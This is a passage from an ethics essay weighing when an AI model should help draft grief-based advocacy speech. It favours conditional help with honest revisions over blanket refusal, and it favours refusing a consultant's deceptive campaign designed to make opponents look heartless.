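Under all three positions, an assistant should not help a group pass someone off as a victim, because neither free expression nor a parent's grief entitles the group to deceive its listeners. The positions also nearly agree on the parent's speech, differing only over a few lines.

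The case for conditional help is stronger than the case for outright refusal with both the replica and the labelled invention. The objection is that listeners may mistake whose opinion the replica expresses or how typical the invented case is. An assistant could prevent most of that confusion by revising the draft, while refusing outright would turn away many honest families.

The engineered campaign is different because a rewrite that opponents could answer decently would not give the consultant what he asked for, which is for them to look heartless if they answer. His request also fully meets the third premise, since the assistant knows the purpose and would write most of the messages. Refusing him does the bereaved very little harm, because each person whose story he wants to use can still ask for help with their own speech.
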